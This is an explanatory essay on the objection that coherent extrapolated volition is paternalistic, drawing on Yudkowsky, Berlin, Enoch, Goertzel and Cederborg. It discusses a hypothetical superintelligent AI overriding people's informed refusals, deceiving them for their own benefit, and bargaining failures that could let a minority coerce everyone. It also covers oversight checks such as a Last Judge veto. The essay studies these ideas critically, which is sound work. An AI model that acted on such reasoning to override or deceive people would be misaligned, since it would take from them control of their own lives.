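# The paternalism and self-determination objection to coherent extrapolated volition

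## What the proposal says and why it is called paternalistic

Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) is a proposal about what goal to give a superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), set it out in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). Under the proposal, the AI would predict what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and would act on those wishes where they agree strongly enough. Yudkowsky did not want the AI to enforce its programmers' moral opinions, and he thought that simply granting people's requests would end as badly as it does in stories about genies.

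The objection is that under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would act on the wishes of hypothetical, improved versions of people, possibly over the protests of the actual people, and so would take away their control over their own lives. The strength of this objection depends on the details of the proposal, which start with the example of a man choosing between two boxes.

### Fred and the diamond

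One of two boxes, A and B, holds a diamond. Fred wants the diamond, guesses that it is in box A, and asks for box A. It is in box B. Yudkowsky calls Fred's request for A his *decision*. He uses *volition*, in a sense peculiar to the essay, for the way in which Fred can still be said to want B. A helper who knows where the diamond is could do any of six things:

- advise Fred to ask for box B;
- open both boxes and let him look;
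- hand him box B;
- destroy box A with a flamethrower;
- quietly move the diamond from box B to box A;
- let Fred make his own mistake, so that he learns to choose boxes more carefully.

Yudkowsky does not rank these responses, but they treat Fred very differently. Advising him or opening the lid gives him the information he lacks and leaves the choice with him, while handing him B or burning A takes the choice away. Moving the diamond is an odd case, because Fred gets both the box he asked for and the thing he wanted, and never learns that anyone stepped in. The only response Yudkowsky rejects outright is that there is no problem because Fred asked for A and got it.

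Yudkowsky describes the problem with giving Fred box A in four ways. Fred would be disappointed by it. He would predictably look back and wish he had taken B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and named A only because he guessed wrong. And he would have chosen B if he had known the facts. All four are true of Fred, so it hardly matters in his case which one a helper relies on, but they are different claims. The third describes what Fred actually wants, while the fourth describes what a better-informed Fred would choose. Yudkowsky builds CEV on the fourth kind of claim.

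A participant in the forum discussion *People are happy, by definition, if their actual values are fulfilled* considers a person who wants a blue box without knowing that it contains death. The participant argues that this person already wants the box and already wants not to die, so an AI can resolve the conflict between those actual wants without consulting an extrapolated self. This seems right, and it means that the box example supports the rest of the proposal less than it first appears to. Most people would accept this sort of help without accepting that an idealized self should speak for them.

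### How the extrapolation works

*Extrapolation* means working out a person's volition from a model of their present mind. Yudkowsky describes the ideal as inserting new knowledge into someone's mind, having them think for a year, or seeing what their opinion is after fifty more years of growing up. Nobody would actually go through this, because the AI would approximate it by predicting the result, using four kinds of change.

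The diamond case illustrates "knew more". Yudkowsky allows that even in this case, Fred might refuse to consider that the diamond could be in box B, refuse to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and still be indignant at finding box A empty. Yudkowsky calls such a volition *muddled*, meaning that it contradicts itself.

"Thought faster" covers better reasoning as well as quicker reasoning. Someone plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks. Given another week to think, they would see and prefer a method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear. They would still want the banana. So far, the extrapolation has corrected only beliefs and methods.

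"Were more the people we wished we were" goes further, because it can change the goals themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve, and he explains that Steve hurts people and someone has to stop him. The AI looks into Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his explanation is a rationalization. It also finds that Fred believes hatred never justifies killing, and that he hopes to become someone who hates no one. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so Yudkowsky leaves the murder out of Fred's volition. Few readers will object, partly because Steve's life is at stake, and stopping a murder can be justified without a theory of what the murderer truly wants. But the same procedure would apply to parts of Fred's life that threaten nobody, and there too the AI would set aside Fred's decisions because of what he hopes to become.

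For the last change, "had grown up farther together", Yudkowsky wants the AI to model how people would argue with and influence one another, rather than what each would conclude alone. A person's extrapolated wishes therefore depend partly on conversations that never took place.

### Coherence, distance and the initial dynamic

The AI acts on *coherence*, which is strong agreement among many people's extrapolated volitions, with no strong disagreement to counter it. Coherence depends on how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a minor, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10%. He also wanted the AI to need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, suppose humanity's unimaginably distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons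 no one today can follow. That would be a fairly good reason to stop people from destroying cheesecake, but a poor reason to fill their lives with it.

Within two days of writing the essay, Yudkowsky had come to regard these rules as features of a pleasant world, and thought they might or might not belong in the AI's starting procedure. A defender of CEV therefore cannot treat them as guaranteed safeguards against meddling.

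Yudkowsky suggests that people's extrapolated volitions might agree because many disputes rest on wrong guesses about facts, poor solutions to problems, or impulses that would matter less in the people we wish we were. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that all of humanity's moral disagreements come down to causes like these. This criticism weakens the case for expecting much agreement, but it is a weaker objection to the definition of coherent extrapolated volition, since Yudkowsky accepts that the extrapolation might find nothing that humanity wants.

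*Distance* measures how hard it would be to explain a person's volition to that person as they are now, with the decision itself as ground zero. At short distance, they would readily agree once it was explained. At medium distance, they would need long education and argument before the volition seemed obvious. Yudkowsky places Fred's change of heart about Steve at this distance. At long distance, the present person would find the volition "blankly incomprehensible".

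Yudkowsky offers CEV as an *initial dynamic*, the first procedure the AI runs. Once the AI had found out what humanity would want, it could rewrite that procedure, replace it with a constitution or a legislature, or shut down. So CEV need not mean permanent guardianship by a machine. But people's extrapolated volitions would still determine what comes next.

The essay describes an aim, and Yudkowsky warns that it "doesn't say how to do it". He has since grown more cautious about when to try. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later page on a site of explanatory articles, he calls CEV unsuitable for the first advanced AI anyone builds, which should probably have a limited task. CEV would give an AI an open-ended mission, its definition is recursive, and even a phrase such as "know more" is hard to define without bringing in unstated values. These are reasons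 to doubt that anyone could carry out CEV safely, whereas the paternalism objection has to hold even if the AI predicts everyone's volition correctly.

### Whose standard, and whose choice

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paternalism* sets three conditions for paternalism. One party must interfere with another's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because the first party believes this will improve the person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. Because the third condition includes the person's values, a helper who forces box B on a protesting Fred is acting paternalistically even if the helper is serving Fred's own love of diamonds.

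Some forms of paternalism are easier to defend than others. Suppose a man is about to walk onto an unsafe bridge and nobody present speaks his language. A *soft* paternalist would hold him back only long enough to find out whether he knows about the danger, and must let him cross if he knows and still wants to. A *hard* paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to stop him anyway. The encyclopedia draws a related line between mistakes about facts and mistakes about values. We may restrain someone who jumps from a window expecting to float, but on the milder view we may not restrain someone who jumps because they value spontaneity. Correcting Fred about the diamond is clearly soft paternalism, but once the extrapolation revises what people care about, it can interfere with choices they made knowingly. The question also arises for more ordinary AI systems. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper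 on designing AI to support human flourishing, leaves open when a system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of their long-term good.

CEV's best defence is that it judges people by their own standards. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, separates paternalism that measures a person against their own "true" or "ideal" self from paternalism that measures them against someone else's values. A doctor who gives blood to a Jehovah's Witness because society thinks the patient's religion is mistaken uses an external standard. In an example of the internal kind, a rider paralysed in a fall asks the hospital to disconnect his ventilator, and an intern wants to refuse because the man is not himself. Two years earlier, he had told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify,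 especially if the person could come to accept the standard by deliberating from their current point of view.

Yudkowsky clearly means CEV to be internal. He writes that the extrapolation has to climb "from the foothills of your current self". *Position* (2026), which argues that AI should be honest and lawful whatever people turn out to want, agrees that CEV is internal but considers this a fault. It calls CEV "volitional all the way down" and points out that an AI following CEV would deceive people for their own benefit if it concluded that idealized humanity approved.

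CEV may be less internal than it sounds, for two reasons. First, the further the volition attributed to a person is from their current wishes, the less clear it is that they could ever reason their way to it. Second, the AI acts on humanity's coherent wishes, so a person whose own volition disagrees is held to a standard that comes from humanity as a whole rather than from them.

### Berlin's impersonation

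Isaiah Berlin attacked this pattern of thought in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his inaugural lecture at Oxford, delivered and published in 1958. His targets were political doctrines in which serving people's "real" selves counts as freeing them. In the text printed in *Four Essays on Liberty*, Berlin (1969) concedes that it is sometimes justifiable to coerce people for the sake of a goal, such as public health, that they would pursue themselves if they were more enlightened. At most, this implies that they would not resist if they were as rational and wise as the person coercing them. The coercer goes further by declaring that they are *already* aiming at the goal, because a hidden rational self within them wants it. The coercer can then ignore everything they actually say and call the result their freedom.

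Berlin calls it "monstrous impersonation" to treat the choice a person would make "if he were something he is not, or at least not yet" as the choice that person has actually made. He accepts that coercing people for their own good may benefit them and even widen their liberty. But he denies that if something is good for a person, that person must have willed it and so is not being coerced. He also points out that the "real" self can easily come to mean something larger than any individual, such as a state or a nation, whose single will then overrules its members.

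It is unclear whether Yudkowsky makes this mistake. He speaks of Fred as *wanting* box B, and he counts it in CEV's favour that humanity never hands its destiny to an outside power. That claim seems to need the equation Berlin attacks, since the people in charge would be extrapolated ones. Elsewhere, though, he says that a CEV "has no moral authority" and that he would not owe it a change of opinion if it disagreed with him. A defender could therefore treat the extrapolation as a prediction that the AI uses to help people, admit that the help will sometimes be coercive, and argue that the benefits justify the coercion. Berlin's argument does not refute this defence, but anyone who adopts it gives up the claim that people under CEV govern themselves, and has to justify the coercion on other grounds.

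The worry goes beyond coercion. Berlin describes the wish to be "a subject, not an object", to make one's own decisions rather than have others make them. A person could receive everything their idealized self would have chosen and still have this wish unfulfilled.

### The objection in premises

Yudkowsky himself supplies the starting point. A person's present decision counts for something in the extrapolation, he says, but if their future self would predictably "shriek in horror", the future self may win. The objection then runs:

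1. An AI that carries out CEV may act on people's extrapolated volitions where these conflict with what people now decide.
2. The fact that a person's idealized self would agree to something does not authorize anyone to impose it on that person against an informed refusal. *Test case: a person who hears the argument and still refuses.*
3. Agreement among other people's idealized selves does not supply the missing authority. *Test case: a minority outvoted by the extrapolated majority.*
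4. In acting on extrapolated volitions, the AI would settle for people the matters through which they make their own lives. *Test case: an idealized humanity that wants people to run their own lives.*
5. Therefore an AI that carries out CEV may override people without authority and take from them the making of their own lives, even if it has predicted their volitions correctly and the results are good.

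## A person who hears the argument and still says no

Yudkowsky thinks that an informed refusal settles the matter between two people, as when Fred says, "I've heard the argument and I still disagree." Someone trying to help a friend should not guess at the friend's volition any further than the friend would readily agree to, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. Yudkowsky allows some exceptions, such as parents and children, but calls them dangerous.

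Yudkowsky gives two reasons for this rule. People are bad at working out what others would want, and they have evolved too strong a tendency to meddle in other people's lives "for their own good". Both are faults in the helper, and an AI that predicted volitions accurately and had no urge to meddle would have neither. He concludes that "different precautions apply" to a genie.

In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives Fred a genie that tries to explain why his wish is dangerous. Fred indignantly tells it to stop talking back and follow orders, and it grants the wish. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between giving Fred this genie and shooting him. That seems right, but Fred cuts the argument off instead of hearing it and rejecting it. The genie could also have protected him by doing nothing. An AI that declines a fatal request leaves Fred as he was. The example is a good argument for declining,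 but it gives much less support to carrying out his idealized self's wishes over his protests, which would change his life in a way he has refused.

### Bad predictions, or a right to refuse?

Fred's plan to murder Steve cannot show how much Fred's refusals count, because the harm would fall on Steve. In *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel rewrote the passage to be about a marriage. Fred decides to marry Susie because, he says, she is smart and sexy. But he also believes that sex appeal is never a good reason to marry, and he hopes to become a being who feels no lust. The AI looks into his mind and finds that Susie attracts him because she reminds him of his mother. A Fred with less of this attraction would give up the marriage and be disgusted with his earlier self. The reasoning that removed the murder from Fred's volition therefore removes the marriage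 too. Goertzel would be "extremely wary" of any being that tried to impose such a volition on him, and he expects most people would feel the same.

Under CEV, the AI would need strong agreement across humanity before it interfered with a marriage, and it might well not find it. But the example is still useful for asking whether Fred's own idealized self could authorize the interference.

Suppose Fred has a friend who watched him go through two earlier marriages, has never been wrong about him, and has nothing to gain. She tells him why he will regret marrying Susie. He listens and says he is marrying her anyway. Most people would think the friend may keep arguing but has no right to get the wedding cancelled, and it is hard to see how an even better record of predictions would change this. If so, the unreliability of other people's predictions is not the only reason for the rule against overriding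 someone's choice.

A defender of CEV can fairly reply that these intuitions come from a world in which nobody predicts other people this well, and that we can't easily set that experience aside. But the exception for children suggests that accuracy isn't what matters most. Parents often misjudge what a six-year-old would want on reflection, yet they are still allowed to overrule the child, because the child cannot yet run a life. Adults have the right to refuse because they are competent enough, and they don't lose it when someone else is more intelligent. A doctor doesn't gain parental authority over a patient by knowing more medicine, and a superintelligence wouldn't gain it over Fred just by knowing far more than he does.

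Treating the rule as a matter of reliability has a further problem. On that view, Fred's refusal counts only as evidence about what he wants. If an AI had already predicted the refusal, hearing it would add no evidence, so it would make no difference whether Fred spoke up. But people who refuse something usually think they are deciding the matter, not just supplying information about themselves.

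Yudkowsky calls it silly and dangerous to argue with your own extrapolated volition, because you would be inventing reasons against a conclusion you would otherwise have reached. But he doesn't assume that someone who disagrees with a CEV is wrong. The dissenter may have missed a reason, have a volition that differs from humanity's, or be someone who would find fault with anything. The extrapolation may also have failed, or a different initial dynamic might have worked out differently. Yudkowsky says he would have to keep making his own decisions in order to grow up, and in this context he remarks that a CEV has no moral authority. A dissenter is therefore free to keep his opinion but has no power to stop what the CEV does.

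Yudkowsky guesses that the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even displaying its reasoning. He wants people to invent their own philosophies, and he wants a CEV that will "shut up and help". His motive is respect for people's intellectual independence, but the friend's rule can't be applied if the AI stays silent, because Fred never hears the argument he is supposed to be free to reject. The AI could act on a volition that Fred would accept only after years of discussion, without ever starting that discussion.

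### Whether hypothetical consent is enough

A defender could say that Fred has consented in the way that counts, because he would agree if he knew more. In *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (2017), the philosopher David Enoch examines when such a claim works. One objection is that consent has its effect only if someone gives it. Yet doctors give blood to unconscious patients partly because the patients would have agreed, and this seems to matter. Enoch proposes asking why actual consent matters in a given case, then checking whether hypothetical consent serves the same purpose.

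Another complaint is that hypothetical consent adds nothing to the justification. If the patient would have agreed because she wants to live, then her wanting to live seems to be reason enough to treat her. Enoch replies that patients might agree out of fear of death, love of their families or a wish to finish a philosophy paper, and that the doctor does not need to know which. Their hypothetical agreement can itself make the treatment permissible. He is less confident in this reply when the condition is "if they were rational", because then we may already be asking what people have reason to do rather than what they would consent to. This is a difficulty for CEV, since "thought faster" includes reasoning better. The more the extrapolation improves Fred's judgment, the closer "Fred would agree" comes to meaning only that the plan is a good one.

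Enoch distinguishes two concerns within the value of autonomy, nonalienation and sovereignty. Nonalienation means living by your own deep commitments. Enoch imagines two patients who refuse a blood transfusion, a woman who is a Christian Scientist and a man who is afraid of needles. Her faith is central to who she is and she endorses her refusal, while he sees his fear as foreign to him and would like to be rid of it. Giving her the transfusion would be an assault on her self, and much more serious than giving it to him. Enoch thinks that if both fell unconscious, doctors could treat the man but would still have a moral reason not to treat the woman.

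Enoch adds that the difference remains even if neither patient would refuse after becoming rational. Suppose an AI predicts that a religious woman would lose her faith if she knew more. Her idealized self might agree to the transfusion, but that agreement would not protect the commitments she actually lives by. Hypothetical consent seems to serve nonalienation only if the extrapolation preserves a person's present deep commitments.

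*Sovereignty* means having the final say over your own affairs. In Enoch's example, his daughter worries about his health and refuses to pass him the salt. His deep commitments have nothing to do with salt. But if he has understood her concern and still insists, the decision is his, and it is irrelevant that he would have decided differently under other conditions. Enoch concludes that hypothetical consent is "no consent at all" when sovereignty is at stake.

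These two concerns lead to different conclusions about Fred's marriage. If he really disowns his attraction to Susie, it resembles the fear of needles, and stopping the wedding might serve his deeper commitments. But the decision about whom to marry is still Fred's, and having those ideals does not transfer it to an AI. Enoch discusses a similar conflict, in which a committed Christian Scientist facing death gives in and asks for the transfusion. Enoch thinks that doctors should clearly give it to him, perhaps because the decision is his, although Enoch allows for other explanations.

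Sovereignty leaves some room for correcting mistakes. If a composer has written a wrong note by accident, fixing it may respect her sovereignty, and the same could hold for giving Fred the box with the diamond in it. Once she insists that the note is right, other people may still have reasons to change it, but they can't plausibly say they are respecting her sovereignty.

Enoch is especially confident that sovereignty matters in politics. If a government ruled in line with everyone's deep commitments but gave the people no say, it would be "still very much a dictatorship". An AI acting for all of humanity is more like a government than like a doctor with one patient, so of his examples, the political one is closest to CEV.

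Overriding Fred may still be justified in some cases. Enoch is unsure whether doctors may treat the man with the fear of needles while he is conscious and refusing, and a large enough benefit might also justify an AI in overriding a refusal. Berlin's argument leaves that defence open, but it rests on the benefit rather than on hypothetical consent. A defender might also argue that some refusals are void, as consent obtained by deception is, perhaps when the person has a moral duty to agree. This could apply to what Fred owes Steve, but he doesn't owe anyone the best possible marriage.

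Enoch leaves open whether sovereignty is valuable in itself or only because people who have the final say usually get to live by their own commitments. This matters a great deal for CEV, because if the second view is right, an accurate enough AI could secure people's commitments for them, and they would lose little by not having the final say. The salt example makes the second view hard to believe, because Enoch has a complaint against his daughter even though none of his commitments is at risk.

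On a stricter view, an extrapolated volition is not legitimate until the person willingly accepts it. An AI could advise Fred to call off the wedding, or even offer to compensate him if he did and never came to think it was for the best. It could step in if his life were in danger. Otherwise, it should let Fred make his own mistake, if it is one, and learn from it. This extends the friend's rule to AIs, but a superintelligence with a model of Fred's mind could probably persuade him to accept almost anything, so his acceptance would mean little without limits on how the AI could obtain it.

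AI companies already have to decide how a model should weigh what users say against what they seem to want. In October 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced changes to the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI wants models to serve what people value, and treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of that. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection explains how models should use conversations, memories and other context to understand people's intentions and preferences. The company also wants models to strengthen people's ability to "understand, choose and act for themselves". The model is supposed to infer what a user wants now, and the user can correct a wrong guess, so this is not a version of CEV.

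### Self-authorship

Goertzel thinks that something would be missing even if the AI were right about Fred and he would one day be grateful to it. CEV bypasses the process by which people grow, individually and together, and gives them a world based on where that growth is expected to lead. Part of being Fred is realizing on his own that he does not love Susie in the right way. If an AI works this out first and arranges his world accordingly, it takes some of his humanity from him. He loses *self-authorship*, which means becoming who you are through your own choices, without anyone working out the result in advance.

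This loss is easy to exaggerate. Nobody has to learn about traffic by being hit by a car, and Fred gives up nothing important if someone else finds his diamond. Marriage is different, because part of its value lies in choosing it. Even if Fred's friends knew for certain that he would propose to Susie in the spring, they couldn't propose for him.

The problem gets worse as the extrapolation goes further. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred is a hunter-gatherer from the Islets of Langerhans, where nobody has heard of artificial intelligence. The AI has to extrapolate what Fred would want the code of a friendly AI to be. To answer that, Fred would need years of education, new skills, answers to moral questions he does not yet know how to ask, and perhaps greater intelligence. Yudkowsky wonders whether today's Fred would recognize any of the people he could become, who would have rejected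 many of the beliefs he grew up with. These future Freds would also differ from one another, and would probably write different AIs.

Yudkowsky points out that today's Fred still has wishes that apply to the question. Fred may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but he would not want anyone to build an AI that covered the solar system with paperclips. This example is convincing, mainly because nearly every future Fred would agree, but it doesn't help to decide which of them should speak for him when they disagree.

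At that point, it is unclear whether the extrapolation is finding out what Fred values or deciding it for him. If his goals were fixed, more knowledge would just help him achieve them, but he wants both to marry Susie and to be free of lust, and no fact about the world determines which wish should give way. The extrapolation favours his wish to be a certain kind of person, but that is just another of his wishes. The order of his experiences may matter too. Fred might be glad that he never married after ten years in a monastery, or glad that he did after ten years with Susie. Both Freds would know a lot, and an AI could predict both perfectly and still not know which one today's Fred should become. Fred has to choose, and his choice partly determines which one he becomes.

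Letting Fred pick the method of extrapolation doesn't help much, because he may be just as divided about that. Letting his idealized self pick it is circular, since the AI needs a method to find out what that self would say. Goertzel notes that under CEV, a single weighting parameter might determine whether Fred "really" wants to marry Susie. He also describes experiments with a probabilistic reasoning system in which he started from inconsistent beliefs and repaired them one at a time. Sometimes the result was very different from the starting point, even though a consistent set of beliefs existed fairly close to where he began. He acknowledges that this is different from CEV, but it suggests that a series of sensible corrections can take someone much further from their present views than consistency requires.

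Yudkowsky has a partial answer. He calls unpredictability in a volition *spread*, and where humanity's course is unpredictable, he wants the AI to leave options open, "waiting for our decision". By the same logic, if Fred's possible futures are divided between the monastery and the marriage, the AI should let him choose. But some choices are easy to predict and still belong to the person making them. Yudkowsky imagines someone who can't decide between living in Detroit and Salt Lake City, but who would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. That person has not chosen to become nicer in this way, let alone to emigrate. If told of the prediction, they could reasonably treat it as advice and turn it down.

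### Working from what people choose now

Goertzel's alternative, coherent aggregated volition, uses "volition" in its ordinary sense, so Fred's volition is to marry Susie and to kill Steve. The AI would start from people's current goals and beliefs, including inconsistent ones. It would then look for a single set of goals and beliefs that does well on logical consistency, compactness, average similarity to the sets people actually hold, and evidence for its beliefs. This set would change as people did their own growing up.

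The drawback is that the AI would keep some of people's present errors. Goertzel accepts that his proposal would probably inherit more of humanity's "bad" aspects than CEV would. Weighing the evidence would correct some false beliefs, such as Fred's belief about which box holds the diamond, but it would not remove cruelty that doesn't depend on a factual mistake. Because the AI would look for goals similar to the ones people already have, widespread prejudices would tend to survive. Goertzel suggests that the AI could count only the goals people show in a reflective frame of mind, which would leave out rage and mania, or that people could learn to be more reflective beforehand. Both suggestions bring back a little idealization, but people would do the reflecting themselves.

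Even so, Fred would not get the final say over his marriage. The AI would still work from one set of goals for everybody, and a set chosen for its average similarity to everyone's goals could be very far from Fred's.

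## A minority outvoted by the extrapolated majority

Suppose the AI extrapolates Fred's volition and finds that he would still marry Susie after learning everything relevant and thinking about it for years. Then nobody can claim that a better-informed Fred would consent to losing her. Under CEV he could lose her anyway, because the AI acts on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on, and Fred is one person among billions.

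Yudkowsky describes the output as the volition of a population and openly accepts that it may not match the best decision of any individual in it. The AI might not need to model each person closely. It could be enough to know, with 99% confidence, that between 78% and 82% of a perfectly extrapolated humanity would support some proposition. Yudkowsky's mailing-list message *Re: Collective Volition* (2004) adds that the procedure concerns what extrapolated humankind would decide, which is a broader question than what it would want. A predicted majority therefore overrules Fred without an actual vote.

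### Power over themselves

Yudkowsky's essay includes an exchange with a reader, Christian Rovner, who was uneasy about two passages. In the first, Yudkowsky imagines humanity split into two coherent blocs, one of 80% and one of 20%. He calls it "a real possibility" that the 80% might disenfranchise the 20%, or make sure that they too grew into "selfish bastards". In the second, he considers that he might belong to the 5% of people whose philosophies would work out to pure libertarianism, and might have thrown away his one chance to free humanity. He responds "the hell with it", since that would still be better than being dead.

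Yudkowsky thinks Rovner is uncomfortable with CEV because Rovner believes some things are wrong whatever anyone thinks of them, while CEV makes right and wrong depend on something like a majority vote. But an AI can only learn about an inalienable right from people who believe in it. Yudkowsky asks whether Rovner would want a small minority's idea of such a right to have power over people who don't share it. Rovner replies, "Not over me, but over themselves."

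Yudkowsky answers that the programmers would still be choosing a procedure for everyone if they did this. When Rovner says that libertarians don't impose their will on others, Yudkowsky urges Rovner to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

He is right that programmers who guaranteed everyone control over their own life would be deciding something on humanity's behalf. But if the guarantee is a mistake, most people lose some power over others who reject that power, whereas if leaving out the guarantee is a mistake, a minority may lose control of their own lives. Calling both choices "imposing" hides the difference Rovner pointed out.

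Yudkowsky concedes that if libertarianism is correct, he is wrong to design a procedure that allows coercion, even after taking his own arguments for caution into account. He used to rule out even the smallest nonconsensual effect of one person on another, but later became unsure because banning such effects would also remove so much of human life. That is a good reason not to ban them all, but it doesn't show that a majority may decide whom Fred marries.

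### Starting with the group

Yudkowsky's main argument for a collective procedure is that it keeps more options open. Extrapolated humanity could decide to give every individual control over their own affairs. If the programmers began with individual control, he argues, nobody could later change the rules for how individuals interact or who counts as an individual, so any mistake in those rules would be permanent. He calls the move from collective to individual rule a "one-way hatch", and says he would favour starting with individuals if the only possible move were from individual to collective rule.

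His hardest cases are people who can't will the help they need. A six-month-old has no wish to become an adult; the plan for that exists in the baby's genes and the parents' minds. An AI that faithfully extrapolated the infant alone might produce a strange, enormously developed infant instead of a grown person. Someone with Alzheimer's disease might likewise lack the mental complexity to want what the rest of us would call rescue. These cases count against a purely individual procedure. But people already accept guardianship for those who can't run their own lives, and that doesn't commit them to accepting it for competent adults. The programmers would have to draw a line between the two, and might draw it badly, but Fred is clearly a competent adult.

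The option of returning to individual rule seems to protect no one if the majority declines to use it, because only the majority can exercise it and the people who need it are those who have been overruled. An 80% bloc that had disenfranchised the other 20% would have little reason to reverse the decision, and the 20% would no longer have a say. Although starting with the group protects humanity against the programmers' mistakes, it doesn't protect a minority against the majority's mistakes, and it doesn't keep all the options open, because disenfranchisement is a one-way step.

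The claim that individuals could never move to collective rule also has a problem, because people under individual control could still agree to be bound by a common decision. Yudkowsky himself asks why people who want the majority to influence them should not choose that individually. They couldn't bind those who refused, and that is the power Rovner objects to. Yudkowsky's worry about mistaken starting rules remains, but part of what he counts as a loss of flexibility is the protection that individual control is meant to provide.

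The *coherence* rule gives a minority some protection, since a strongly opposed minority can block a weakly held majority wish. But when Yudkowsky revised the essay, he suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the initial dynamic entirely, without a political compromise. He wanted compromise in writing ordinary rules but not in writing the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove by compromise. This makes it easier for humanity to replace a bad initial design, but it also weakens the minority's protection at the stage where the majority could do it the most lasting harm.

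### Why not write in a Bill of Rights?

Yudkowsky opposes having the programmers protect minorities by putting certain rights beyond the majority's reach. He imagines al-Qaeda's programmers building a superintelligence and honestly wanting to avoid ruining the future. He would advise them not to write their own moral principles into it, however certain they felt, and he follows the same advice himself. If he wrote down ten rights, he expects that at least three would be wrong. As he sees it, either humanity has the power to decide or the programmers do, and a programmer who fixes the outcome in advance is taking over the world.

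This is a strong argument against long lists of rights, and against programmers who trust their own moral judgment. It is weaker against any fixed protection at all, because the programmers can't avoid fixing some things. They have to decide whose minds the AI extrapolates, how much each one counts and how much agreement is enough. Yudkowsky admits that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He has already written in equal weight for every living person, a moral principle that plenty of people have rejected. His disagreement with Rovner is therefore about how much to write in, and whether a person's authority over their own life belongs among those few fixed principles.

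Yudkowsky guesses that the AI's successor would have a Bill of Rights anyway, because humanity would want one. He predicts that the majority will complain afterwards that nobody should ever have put any of those rights to a vote. But a majority will only make that complaint about rights it recognizes, and a minority most needs the rights that the majority doesn't recognize.

### The Last Judge

Yudkowsky instead offers Rovner the *Last Judge*, a person who would look at the predicted outcome before it took effect and could approve or stop it, but not change it. The programmers could also halt the project at any point before the final start, but not steer it.

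Yudkowsky is uneasy even about this, and asks whether people in the past should have a veto over the future. He imagines showing America in 2000 to Americans in 1800. Abolitionists might be glad that slavery had ended, but even most of them would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. Others would be horrified that federal law had forced abolition on every state. He concludes that something about a good future is guaranteed to horrify us, because morality will have improved. A judge's horror is therefore poor evidence that anything has gone wrong.

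Arbital illustrates the same dilemma with ancient Greeks who build a CEV. They may reject the result if they look at it, because it contains no glorious deaths in battle. If they refuse on principle to look, a programming error may turn their world into paperclips. Arbital suggests that a volunteer could inspect the result in a room full of explosives, which would go off if the volunteer rejected it, so that the programmers learn nothing they could use to steer the next attempt.

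This veto gives ordinary people very little protection. They don't hold it, and the person who does may not share their view of what is intolerable. In the example from 1800, enslaved people had the most to gain from the future, but they were very unlikely to have a say in choosing the judge. The veto is also all or nothing. A judge who saw a splendid future in which 1% of people were treated badly would have to reject or approve the whole of it, and might reasonably approve it, after which nobody would have a veto.

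Arbital also describes a more elaborate check, in case most of humanity turns out to be selfish. The AI would work out everyone's CEV, then let the combined volition of the people who contributed to the project, weighted by their contributions, accept or reject it. If they rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people's extrapolated selves that would act without any concern for others if they had the power. The contributors would vote on that result too, and a second rejection would shut the AI down. This would prevent some terrible outcomes, but a minority with no part in the project would benefit only if the contributors happened to object on its behalf.

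### How 1% could take everything

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Thomas Cederborg (2023) found that under one way of combining volitions, the danger could come from a tiny minority as well as from a large majority. In the version that Arbital describes, delegates for each extrapolated person negotiate in a kind of parliament, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for a single person torn between several moral theories. The delegates bargain as though a random draw would settle the vote, although the AI never makes the draw. This rule is meant to stop a narrow majority from ignoring everyone else.

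Cederborg imagines a small group of fanatics who sincerely want the AI to hurt all heretics as much as possible. The heretics' delegates must act as though the fanatics could win the draw, so they will agree to a terrible punishment to avoid a worse one.

In 2023, Yudkowsky added a note to Arbital conceding the flaw, with an example that is easy to work through. Suppose 1% of people would create Hell for everyone else. Give an ordinary person's good future a value of 1, an empty future a value of 0, and Hell a value of −100. If negotiations fail and the draw picks a dictator, the ordinary person's expected value is:

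0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

A negotiator should accept any deal that is better than what happens if the talks fail. Here, failure leads to the draw, which has an expected value slightly below zero for the 99%, so they would rather give the hostile 1% all the resources in the universe and get nothing themselves. If the hostile group only wanted to do harm worth −10, the expected value would be 0.89, and the others would refuse any deal that left them with less. At −50, it would be 0.49. The worse the harm a group wants to do, the more it can demand for not doing it. It can do this without bluffing, and in this example the group really would prefer to create Hell if it won.

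Yudkowsky agrees that this is more than enough reason not to bargain from a random-dictator baseline. But the flaw comes from that baseline, which not every version of CEV uses. The 2004 essay has no lottery. If 1% of people want Hell and everyone else objects, there is no coherence, so the AI does nothing about it and the 1% can't use the threat of Hell to bargain.

However, removing the lottery brings back the majority problem. Cederborg (2025), in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, considers an AI that always picks the option that would beat every alternative in a head-to-head vote, if there is one. If 51% of people agreed on everything and thought it would be "sort of nice" to hurt the other 49%, the AI would hurt them. In ordinary politics, a majority that barely cared would drop the idea for fear of civil war, but a superintelligence removes that risk.

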